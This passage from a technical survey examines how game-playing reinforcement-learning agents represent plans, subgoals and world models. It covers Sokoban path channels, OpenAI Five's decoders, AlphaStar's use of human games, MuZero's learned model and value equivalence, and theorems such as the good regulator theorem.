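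The agent sometimes gives itself extra time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that it often walks in a small circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps before moving, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. Training didn't directly reward planning, but circling apparently prevents enough fatal mistakes to make up for the lost reward.

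Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read the two concepts in a copy, the more additional levels that copy tended to solve when given time to think. This correlation is expected if the agent uses the concepts to plan, but it is fairly weak evidence by itself because many things improve together early in training.

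### Making the agent take the long way round

Interventions provide the strongest evidence. To write a value such as "left" or "never" onto a square, Bush and colleagues added the trained probe's vector for that value, $w_k$, to the activity $g$ at that position:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short option. To intervene, the researchers wrote "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from untrained, random probes.

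| Layer | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between probes. The agent had only two routes, so almost anything that disrupts the short one may send it down the other. The trained vectors still did much better, though the gap was least convincing for boxes in the first layer.

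Another intervention is harder to dismiss in this way because it made the agent play better. Bush and colleagues made 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without thinking time. They wrote in an arrow leading the agent into the corridor, as if its plan already extended back to the entrance. With this part of the plan supplied, the agent solved levels without the thinking time it would otherwise have needed.

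All these levels were handmade, but the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult levels from a standard collection and tried to change individual moves. Rewriting the arrow for a box had the intended effect 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% when success with any of the three alternative directions counted. For the agent's own arrows, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. Box interventions tended to fail when the new push would have stranded the box, which suggests that the network doesn't simply follow any arrow.

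Du and Chung (2026) partly checked these results in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave a team of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans, but withheld the original results. Du and Chung had divided the original paper into 11 findings, and the team recovered an average of 8.33 of them, doing best on the probes. The check is not fully independent, because Chung worked on both papers and the AI models may have been trained on the first one. But memory can't have helped much, because other research systems built on some of the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings. The team did not discover that the agent plans in two directions at once, for which the evidence comes from the network's weights.

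### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the planning process in another copy of the agent, trained for two billion steps. They could read the arrows without probes. If a "push right" channel is strongly active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from there. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are *path channels*, which store future moves of the boxes or the agent. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later moves, so the agent can plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times.

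When the researchers erased what the path channels carried over from one step to the next, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the success rate by 41.3%.

The network extends its plans with *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies the same way at every square. Some kernels copy a "push right" arrow one square to the right, which continues a path forwards from a box, and others copy it one square to the left, which continues a path backwards from a target. Other kernels add turns to the path. Together, the kernels encode part of a world model, because they capture where a box goes when pushed.

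Consider this small board, with open floor all around it so that the agent can get behind the box:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| **box** | a | b |
| c | d | e |
| f | g | **target** |

The network starts with arrows next to the visible objects. The box gets two, down and right. Square g gets a right arrow and square e a down arrow, because a push from either would put a box on the target. Next, the forward kernels copy the box's down arrow to c and its right arrow to a. The backward kernels copy g's right arrow to f and e's down arrow to b. The arrows now form two complete routes, one down through c to f and then right, the other right through a to b and then down. Routes through d need more turns, and the kernels for turning are weaker.

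The box can't follow both routes. Where two arrows share a square, each suppresses the other, so a small advantage quickly grows until only one remains. On a board with two equally good routes like these, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a slight bias in the weights led the network to settle on down. When they removed the connections that let the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

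If there is a wall on g, it blocks the route through c and f, and the network marks it with a negative value. The kernels that copy arrows also copy negative values, so this one spreads back through f and c to the box. The down arrow weakens and the route through a and b takes over, so the network drops the blocked route without trying it on the board.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this mechanism on a larger level by making the negative values at a wall positive. The plan then went through the wall. In a test using 512 levels, the same change stopped an arrow from weakening 85.1% of the time in the channels for distant moves, but only 48.9% in the channels for moves coming soon, where negative values also help settle conflicts between arrows.

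The researchers also used the mechanism to improve the agent. On long zigzag levels, its plans faded before they connected, and it failed on boards larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 by 25.

Four more training runs produced the same kinds of channels and kernels, even though identical behaviour doesn't require identical concepts, as Susan and Greg showed. The network's design probably encourages this solution, since its memory is laid out like the board and can easily store a direction for each square. Bush and colleagues found preliminary evidence of the same two concepts in a network without recurrent memory, though it also processed the board as a grid. An agent with a very different design might plan using different concepts.

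### Targets, path or success?

The path has the best claim to being represented. The arrows predict the agent's future moves, and changing them changes what it does.

The network also has channels that mark the targets and organise its planning. The second role matters more, because the targets are already visible in the input. Bush and colleagues showed the network boards with no agent on them, so nothing could push the boxes. It still drew routes from boxes to targets, though some later vanished. It also drew routes on boards with five or six boxes and targets instead of four.

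There is less evidence that the network represents *which* target comes next. In the 2024 study, interventions with a probe for the next target worked at most 13.2% of the time. The choice of target may just be a matter of which arrows happen to connect.

The marked targets come close to a represented goal, since they stand for places where boxes should end up and the network extends paths backward from them. But their role as goals is built into the weights, so, as with the chess networks, reversing the rules would presumably not change the agent's goals until it was retrained. A good test would be to alter only the weights that start paths at targets, so that they started paths at some other kind of square instead. If the agent then pushed boxes to the new squares, the network's goal would be separable from its means of reaching it.

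The 2025 study argues that the path channels contain a learned value function, because targets contribute positive values, obstacles contribute negative ones, and the stronger path wins. It calls the agent a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. The earlier study looked for a representation of each plan's value, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search by comparing whole plans. The two results are compatible if the comparison happens square by square. In that case, though, the strength of an arrow seems to reflect whether a route connects more than how good the outcome would be.

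The agent does have an explicit value output. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect it works by counting the active squares in the path channels. Training uses this estimate to judge the agent's moves, but the finished agent doesn't use it to choose them. Like the winning signal in BT4, it may only indicate how well the game is going.

One experiment shows how far the network's internal values can differ from its reward. Each step reduces the agent's reward, so a good value function should favour short routes, and the agent normally takes them. Taufeeque and colleagues planted two partly finished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The agent chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two squares short, it chose the shorter one. The agent usually takes short routes because they usually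 connect first. Its behaviour is reliably directed at short solutions, even though the path channels contain no measure of length for it to minimise.

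## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: subgoals in long strategy games

In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board, including the targets it plans around, but agents in long strategy games have much less information. In Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling a character called a hero, fight across a large map. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the game, chooses about 20,000 actions in a typical 45-minute game, whereas a chess game usually lasts about 80 moves. It sees only the parts of the map near its own team's units and buildings, so it has to infer what the opponents are doing elsewhere.

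StarCraft II poses similar problems. Each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. There are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

If the only reward came at the end of the game, an agent would have to learn from a single number which of its thousands of actions had helped. Human players cope by pursuing subgoals, such as taking a particular tower in the next minute or two. Researchers have often tried to give agents this ability through hierarchical reinforcement learning, which adds a layer of longer-lasting actions. OpenAI Five and DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, had no such layer, yet both played at a very high level by 2019. They may therefore have formed subgoals of their own, although both also learned from more than wins and losses.

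### OpenAI Five's reward

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a recurrent network with about 159 million weights. Five copies control the five heroes. The network trained for ten months through self-play, playing a fifth of its games against older versions of itself. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

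Winning was only one of many events that earned a reward in training:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 |
| Death of the agent's own hero | −1 |
| Each second outside the hero's assigned part of the map | −0.15 |

OpenAI's researchers wrote the reward list at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game. Most of the rewarded events are things that experienced players pursue on the way to a win. Training also subtracted the opposing heroes' average reward from each hero's own, so the agent lost reward when the other team took a tower.

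The table lists a higher reward for a barracks than for winning, but every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40% every ten minutes of play. After half an hour, a barracks was worth 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3.

Even so, maximising this reward was not quite the same as maximising the chance of winning. Berner and colleagues found by accident that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero made it win about 55% of its games against the unchanged version. They believe training had not produced this improvement because the change left the total reward about the same.

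### AlphaStar's human examples

AlphaStar's main reward depended only on the result of the game, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave it extra help by first training the network to imitate human players in 971,000 recorded games, all from the top 22% of players. Imitation alone produced an agent that ranked above 84% of human players.

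Reinforcement learning came next, in a "league" where some agents were trained to find weaknesses in the others. DeepMind (2019) stresses that all the league's initial agents had been trained on human games. Human play continued to influence the agents during reinforcement learning. They incurred a penalty when their move probabilities departed from the imitator's, and they sometimes received extra reward for following a *build order*, the sequence in which a human player had constructed the first 20 buildings and units. After 44 days, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

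Vinyals and colleagues explain why they needed these examples. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will use aircraft badly at first and lose more often, so it learns to go back to ground units. It would have to take a long series of correct actions by chance before aircraft helped it win.

A smaller experiment, on one map and with shorter training, measured how much the human data mattered:

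| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, an opponent that never acts scores 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" computer player scores 418. The agent that learned without human games was weaker than this computer player, which is meant for beginners. Longer training might have helped, but AlphaStar's success is poor evidence that an agent can discover the concepts of StarCraft from wins and losses alone, because many of AlphaStar's strategic ideas may have come from the people it imitated.

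### Reading the future from OpenAI Five's memory

OpenAI Five had almost no human games to copy, so any subgoals it formed would be more interesting than those of an agent that could have learned them from people. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for subgoals in the network's memory. They reasoned that the agent would need this memory to act consistently over long stretches of a game, so it should contain information about plans.

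They trained a second set of networks, called *decoders*, to predict future events from the memory. These events included the hero reaching a certain place, its team destroying a tower, and the other team destroying one of the agent's buildings. A decoder does the same job as a probe, but these had several layers and could carry out more computation of their own. The correct answer at step $t$ was

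$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\; x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise. The number γ was 1 − 1/900, so the answer fades gradually as one goes back in time from the event. It is about 0.78 half a minute before a tower falls and 0.47 a minute and a half before. If no tower is going to fall, it stays at 0.

Training used 34-second slices of play, which often ended before the event the decoder was predicting. In those cases, training used the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice as the target. Value estimates are trained to account for distant rewards in the same way.

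The decoders could correctly predict objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead (the paper's abstract says "minutes"). Raiman and colleagues tested them on 1,000 self-play games, using agents from different stages of training. Predictions of the team's own objectives were best after about 10,000 updates of the agent, while predictions of the opponents' objectives were still improving at 56,000. The decoders also made correct predictions earlier for agents with more training.

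In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. In the second game, they predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy base. When an enemy hero arrived to defend it, the decoders stopped predicting that the attack would continue.

### Foreseeing a tower's fall and aiming at it

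Raiman and colleagues take these results as evidence that the agent forms goals and plans. But the decoders also predicted events that the agent can't have been aiming at, such as the loss of its own buildings. In one scene they predicted that a hero would die, but it narrowly escaped. As with BT4's losing signal, being able to decode an event doesn't mean the event is a goal.

The rewards offer a simpler explanation. OpenAI Five computes both its moves and its value estimate from the same memory. To estimate the reward still to come, it has to predict which towers each side will lose. The memory would therefore need to hold this information even if the agent didn't use it to choose moves.

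The decoders may instead have predicted the future from the current situation. Three heroes walking towards a weak tower will probably attack it, and a decoder could learn to predict the attack from their positions. Raiman and colleagues report neither baseline probes nor interventions, the two checks that Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban.

There is some evidence that the decoded information was specific to each hero. Berner and colleagues describe two heroes who began attacking a tower until opponents chased them away. The decoders' estimates of whether these heroes would help destroy the tower rose and then fell to zero, even though the team's computer-controlled units destroyed it half a minute later. The estimates therefore depended on each hero's part in the attack as well as on the fate of the tower. This information is closer to an intention, but it could still be a forecast of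 what the hero was likely to do.

The same ambiguity arises with language models. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that stronger evidence of planning requires an intervention to affect both the future target and the steps that prepare for it. In Dota 2, researchers might write "attack the left tower" into the agent's memory and check whether the heroes gather on the left before they attack.

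Even a successful experiment might describe the agent's plans in the wrong terms. When Bush and colleagues tried their method on another game, the concept of direction that had worked in Sokoban fitted poorly. The agent seemed to plan which squares to visit over roughly the next 16 steps, but the researchers suspected that even this concept only correlated with the ones it used to plan. Similarly, OpenAI Five might plan to gather its heroes and win a fight, which usually results in the tower's fall.

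### Later work: switching subgoals on

A newer study went beyond prediction, using a different kind of agent and much simpler tasks. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict the actions of expert agents that had to visit coloured locations in a certain order. Some tasks took place on a grid, and others used a simulated four-legged robot. The training data included no rewards and no labels showing which location an expert was heading to.

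On the grid, a simple probe could still decode the expert's current subgoal from the network's activity, with confidence that rose as the expert moved. The researchers then trained a small *controller* for each subgoal. Each controller changes the activity $e$ in one layer to $e + Ue$, where $U$ is a matrix of learned weights. Switching on the right controllers in turn made the network visit the locations in new orders and longer sequences than it had been trained on.

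The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, but the subgoal remained easy to read up to the last layer. Information can apparently stay readable after the point where changing it has the most effect. The experiment is also limited because each controller learned from examples of agents pursuing its subgoal, so the controller itself may have supplied some of the skill.

Kobayashi and colleagues therefore trained another network to find controllers without being told the subgoals. It learned to switch controllers at almost exactly the moments when the experts changed destination. Choosing among these controllers also made it possible to learn harder tasks that gave a single reward, at the end. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same network failed because random variation in its individual actions succeeded only about once in a million attempts.

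Subgoals can therefore make a distant reward much easier to learn from. But these subgoals came from watching experts who already had them, and some of AlphaStar's probably did too.

### What the designers supplied

The reward list weakens the claim that OpenAI Five discovered its subgoals. The agent was rewarded directly for destroying a tower, so it did not have to work out that destroying towers helps to win the game. It did have to learn how to destroy one, when to give up an attack and which heroes to send, since the list does not cover these.

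OpenAI's researchers also gave the network about 16,000 values at each step instead of the picture on the screen, so it did not have to discover that the world contains separate units with health and positions. They used scripts to choose which items to buy. To help the agent learn to fight Roshan, a powerful monster, they varied the monster's health in training so that it was sometimes easy to kill. Otherwise, the agent would have learned to avoid Roshan before it was strong enough to win.

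Some groupings do seem to be the agent's own. The network represents each action or item by a list of numbers, and Raiman and colleagues measured how closely these lists pointed in the same direction. At the start, the lists for actions with similar functions were no more alike than any others. They grew more alike until about 30,000 updates, while the average similarity over all pairs hardly changed. The rewards don't specify which actions are alike. But the researchers chose the pairs in advance, so the result concerns similarities that people already recognised.

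Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller agent on wins and losses alone. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program that can defeat beginners and 254 for the version that beat OG. It learned much more slowly than a similar agent with the full reward and played the early game less well, but it learned to coordinate fights later on. So at least some teamwork doesn't depend on rewards for intermediate events. The study of subgoals did not cover this agent.

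Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a simpler strategy game, in which two players expand across a partly hidden grid and try to capture each other's base. The agent learned without human games, and its only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

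This agent also had help from its designers, who at first placed the players' bases only two to six squares apart because an untrained agent almost never captures a distant one. They increased the distance in five stages as the agent improved. They also included in its input a record of where it had seen the enemy base, so it didn't have to learn to remember the location. Designers can also supply concepts through separate training targets. For example, the Stratego program in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) has a network that learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces by being shown the correct answers.

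Still, the Generals.io agent was not rewarded for any subgoal, so it is a better place than OpenAI Five to look for subgoals that an agent has formed itself. A natural candidate is capturing a castle. This uses up 40 to 50 soldiers and leaves the player weaker for a while, but the castle then produces new soldiers for as long as the player holds it. If changing the agent's internal activity made it head for a different castle and gather the soldiers to take it, the subgoal could not have come from a list of rewards.

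## MuZero: an agent that has to invent its own description of the game

AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions, but it never had to learn what a move does. When its search considered a knight move, a program containing the rules worked out the new board, listed the legal replies and checked whether the game was over. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, has to learn a substitute for this program. The substitute is trained to predict success, but the training doesn't specify how the substitute should describe the game.

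### Three learned functions

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three functions, each a neural network:

- The *encoding* function $h$ turns what the agent has observed so far into a *hidden state* $s^0$, which is a large array of numbers.
- The *dynamics* function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
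- The *prediction* function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$.

When MuZero searches a knight move followed by a pawn capture, it encodes the current board once. It then applies $g$ once for each move and uses $f$ to evaluate each result. After the encoding, the search uses hidden states instead of board positions.

In training, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes the first position and feeds the next five actions to the dynamics function. It then adjusts all three functions together to reduce

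$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\,E_{\text{reward}}(k) + E_{\text{value}}(k) + E_{\text{moves}}(k)\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Each $E(k)$ is the error in a prediction made $k$ steps ahead. The reward term, which is new, compares the predicted reward with the actual one. The other terms work as they do in AlphaZero's training. No term compares the hidden state with the board. As Schrittwieser and colleagues point out, this leaves MuZero free to invent whatever internal rules for the game make its planning most accurate.

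MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games. It still had some help with the rules, because it received a list of the legal moves in the current position, though not in the hypothetical positions it considered during search.

MuZero, unlike AlphaZero, also learns to predict reward. In Atari games, the search adds up the points that the dynamics function predicts and favours actions that lead to more. This prediction is a better candidate for a represented goal than the winning signal in BT4, because it demonstrably steers action. As with AlphaZero, though, people wrote the search program, which treats more points as better.

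### When two positions can count as one

Consider two tic-tac-toe boards with O to move.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| X | – | O |
| O | X | X |
| X | – | O |

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| O | – | X |
| X | X | O |
| O | – | X |

The two boards share only the centre mark and the two empty squares. But neither player can complete a line on either board, so both games must end in a draw. An agent could give both boards the same hidden state, something like "drawn, with the top and bottom middle squares free", without playing any worse.

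*Value equivalence* makes this idea precise. In the version that Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) define in *Proper Value Equivalence*, a model is equivalent to the real environment for a set of policies Π if

$$\tilde v_\pi(s) = v_\pi(s) \quad \text{for every situation } s \text{ and every policy } \pi \in \Pi$$

Here $v_\pi(s)$ is the reward an agent following policy π can actually expect from situation $s$, and $\tilde v_\pi(s)$ is the reward it can expect according to the model.

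The choice of policies matters a great deal. If Π contains only perfect play by both sides, the empty board also has a value of 0, and these values give no reason to distinguish it from the two drawn boards. If Π includes careless play, they have to be kept apart, because a player can still lose from the empty board. (MuZero would have to distinguish them anyway to predict the moves.)

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) gives an earlier and stricter definition. It tests a model one step at a time, using a set of policies and a set of functions that each assign a number to every situation. For each policy and function, the model must correctly predict the immediate reward plus the discounted average of the function's value in the next situation. If a function assigns 1 to a single situation and 0 to all others, the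 model has to predict the probability of reaching that situation next. If there is a function like this for every situation, and the policies together try every action, only the true model passes.

Pairing one policy with one function constrains a model very little. In a world with 9 situations and 4 actions, the model has 288 free transition probabilities, but the pair provides only 9 equations.

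Under the 2021 definition, several models can remain even when Π contains every policy. Planning perfectly in any of them gives a policy that is also optimal in the real environment, but the models can be wrong about a lot else. Grimm and colleagues found one for a small grid of four rooms that included many diagonal moves that were impossible on the real grid, but its errors cancelled out, so it still had the correct value for every policy.

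MuZero's training has a weaker guarantee. Grimm and colleagues show, with some simplifications, that reducing its loss pushes the model towards value equivalence for only the agent's current policy. The guarantee of optimal play requires equivalence for every policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation. When Grimm and colleagues also trained MuZero on the values of its past policies, its Atari scores improved slightly.

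Training can also erase distinctions that matter. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) proved that losses like MuZero's can lead to wrong values if the model makes random predictions. Suppose a coin toss decides a game, with heads worth +1 and tails −1. If the model predicts heads when the real coin lands tails, the loss pulls the value of heads towards −1. Over many tosses, both values drift towards 0. The original MuZero avoids this problem because its dynamics function always gives the same result for the same input.

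### What the learned model contains

De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained MuZero on MountainCar, a task of driving a car up a hill. The car's position and velocity fully describe the situation, and MuZero's hidden state had only four numbers, so the researchers could plot it. MuZero had largely preserved the map of positions and velocities, but it had stretched some regions and compressed others. Situations with nearly the same position and velocity could end up far apart if one was much closer to success than the other.

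It isn't very surprising that the map survived, because the input contained both quantities and four numbers are enough to hold them. The stretching is more informative because it reflects what the agent was trained to achieve.

De Vries and colleagues also compared two ways of computing a hidden state for the same moment. One was to encode what the agent observed at that moment, and the other was to encode an earlier observation and apply the dynamics function repeatedly. The resulting paths diverged, often into completely different regions. MuZero can therefore represent the same situation differently when it observes it and when it predicts it, and nothing in its loss requires the two representations to match.

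In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained a decoder to turn MuZero's hidden states back into boards or screens. In Go on a small board and in Gomoku, where five stones in a row win, the decoded boards were accurate a few moves ahead but blurry after 20. In the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, errors appeared sooner, especially for small moving objects.

These pictures can overstate or understate what MuZero's hidden state contains. Guei and colleagues trained the decoder and the agent together, which added a pressure to preserve the board that ordinary MuZero training lacks. In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball, but the agent scored about 359 points, which would be hard to do without keeping track of the ball. A ball covers very few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error.

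The decoder also showed that the search considers impossible positions. In Gomoku, it tried placing stones on occupied points and continued after the game was over. In one line, Black had already won when White also completed five in a row, yet the predicted value still favoured Black. Predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game. MuZero's hidden state has to carry the information that someone has won, because the search has no rules to mark the end of a game.

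### Policies unlike its own

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested value equivalence directly by comparing the total reward that the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with the total reward the agent would really get. The study trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play Breakout.

The model was almost perfect when predicting one step ahead on the agent's own policy. Its errors grew with each further step, even within the five or ten steps used in training, and were larger for sequences of actions that the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also misjudged the policies that the same agents later learned. An agent with such a model may be unable to discover a better way to play by thinking ahead, because the model doesn't show that the new way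 is better.

He and colleagues tested how much the model could do alone by replacing the value estimates in the search with random continuations inside the model and removing the guidance of the agent's policy. The search then failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. In the pole task it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. The policy normally keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more reliable.

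The results for Go look much better. Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero think for up to ten seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it still kept up with AlphaZero, which had the real rules. But both programs had a trained policy to guide them, so the experiment mainly tested lines of play that a strong player would consider. Errors may also cancel out. Guei and colleagues found that in Go, the average of several predicted values was much more accurate than a single prediction made far ahead, because some were too high and others too low. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, however, very large searches made play worse.

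Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) apply a stricter standard in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. They call a model *faithful* if its predicted hidden states match the encodings of what really happens and if different situations never share a hidden state. Giving the two drawn boards the same hidden state would violate the second condition, although it doesn't make the agent play worse.

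They tested three other agents on simple physical tasks, including TD-MPC2, which uses a loss related to MuZero's. None succeeded by modelling the dynamics accurately. When TD-MPC2 learned from images to swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart, it could earn a high reward even though the hidden states it predicted had almost no relation to what followed. The researchers then removed its reward, value and policy components and planned with the dynamics alone. Performance on these tasks fell sharply, so the removed components must have been compensating for the poor model.

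### Goals that draw the distinctions

MuZero's designers let its goal shape its description of the game because predicting every detail wastes effort. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon propose in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) that minds work this way in general. On their account, a goal determines both what an agent prefers and which differences it notices, whereas reinforcement learning usually starts with a description of the possible situations and then adds a reward.

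Suppose someone can take six routes to walk to a park. If they only want to get there, all six can count as the same. If they also want coffee, the routes that pass a café form one group and the rest another. Amir and colleagues take this idea of grouping things by purpose partly from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of around the seventh century, who argued that people group different objects as "cups" because the objects can all be used for drinking.

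Formally, they define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over *experiences*, which are sequences of observations and actions. Distributions that rank equally belong to the same *telic state* (from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose). The agent constructs these groups from its goal, within limits that the world sets, rather than discovering them in the world.

By itself, the goal of winning at chess would group strategies only by how likely they are to win, which is little help in choosing an opening move. Amir and colleagues suggest that a player does better with more immediate goals at that stage, such as developing the pieces and controlling the centre. They also give an algorithm that creates an intermediate goal when the agent can't reach a group of strategies through small changes to its policy.

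MuZero draws finer distinctions without adding goals. Two chess positions may offer the same chance of winning but need different moves, so MuZero can't merge them and still predict the policy. The distinctions the agent needs therefore depend as much on how the game works as on the goal. The MountainCar result fits this, since the hidden state followed both the physics of the car and its distance from success. Amir and colleagues support their theory with existing research on brains and behaviour and a small worked example, but do not test it on game-playing agents.

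### Is it a description of the world?

A set of concepts shaped by one goal can be accurate about the world without being complete. MuZero can learn whatever hidden states help it play, but the rules of the game still determine which moves win. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this kind of model a task-relevant misspecification, because it is right about value even where it is wrong about what the agent would observe. Similarly, a map of an underground railway can get the connections right and the distances wrong, which makes it useful for planning a train journey but not a walk.

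The more of the world affects the goal, the more of it such a description has to include. In Go, almost any stone may matter later, so an agent that plays well has to keep track of most of the board, whereas in a video game it can ignore the scenery. The mathematics of value equivalence suggests that more varied goals would require a more accurate description. Theorems about successful agents likewise imply only that an agent must make the distinctions its tasks test.

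A new goal could require information that the merged state lacks. Suppose a drawn game of tic-tac-toe now goes to whoever holds more squares in the left-hand column. X wins on the first of the two boards above and O on the second. An agent that had merged the two boards could not tell who was winning, and no amount of search from the merged state would help.

Researchers could test whether a trained MuZero would be this badly placed by freezing its encoding and dynamics functions and retraining only the parts that predict rewards, values and moves for the new rule. If it quickly learned to play well, its hidden states must have kept more of the game than the old goal required. The MountainCar results suggest that this could happen in simple tasks, where the agent has room to keep details it doesn't need.

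## Proofs about what a successful agent must know

The experiments described so far concern particular agents, and other agents might work differently. Researchers have also proved several theorems that apply to every agent that performs well enough, whatever its design. These theorems show that a successful agent's behaviour carries information about its world, but the amount depends on what the agent has to be good at.

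### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt is more than fifty years old. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a *regulator*, which is anything that responds to events in order to control an outcome. Their examples include an airport control tower and a hunter shooting at a pheasant that may fly past at any angle. They measured success by the entropy of the outcome $Z$,

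$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k)$$

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and rises as outcomes become more varied. Their theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators follows a fixed rule $h: S \to R$, which assigns one response to each event in the system.

To prove this, suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two different ways. If the responses lead to different outcomes, always choosing the one with the more common outcome would make the outcomes less varied, so this regulator can't be among the best. If they lead to the same outcome, switching between them adds needless complexity, so the simplest regulator always uses the same one.

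Conant and Ashby call the rule $h$ a model of the system and conclude that the brain must also form models of its environment. But the rule may be trivial. A heater that is always on follows the rule "whatever happens, stay on", which counts as a model of any house where this keeps the temperature constant. People still dispute whether Conant and Ashby's paper proves what its title claims, though more than 1,700 works have cited it, according to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024).

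*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every agent able to keep itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states. An observer can always interpret such an agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that update consistently as the agent senses more. But the observer chooses which states are acceptable, and the beliefs may be trivial, as they would be for the heater. A proof that an agent needs a substantial model has to assume that the agent can do more than stay within acceptable states.

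### An agent with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) requires that the agent can pursue many different goals. The agent's world has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability $p$ of moving to a particular next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal as input.

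A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The goal's *depth*, $n$, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the allowed *failure rate*.

The theorem states that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate of every transition probability $p$. The error of the estimate is at most

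$$\varepsilon_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}\cdot p\,(1-p)}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an optimal agent (δ = 0), the bound simplifies to $\sqrt{0.5/(n-1)}$. This is 0.1 at a goal depth of 51 and 0.01 at a depth of 5,001. For an agent that succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent, the error bound reaches 0.1 at a depth of 101.

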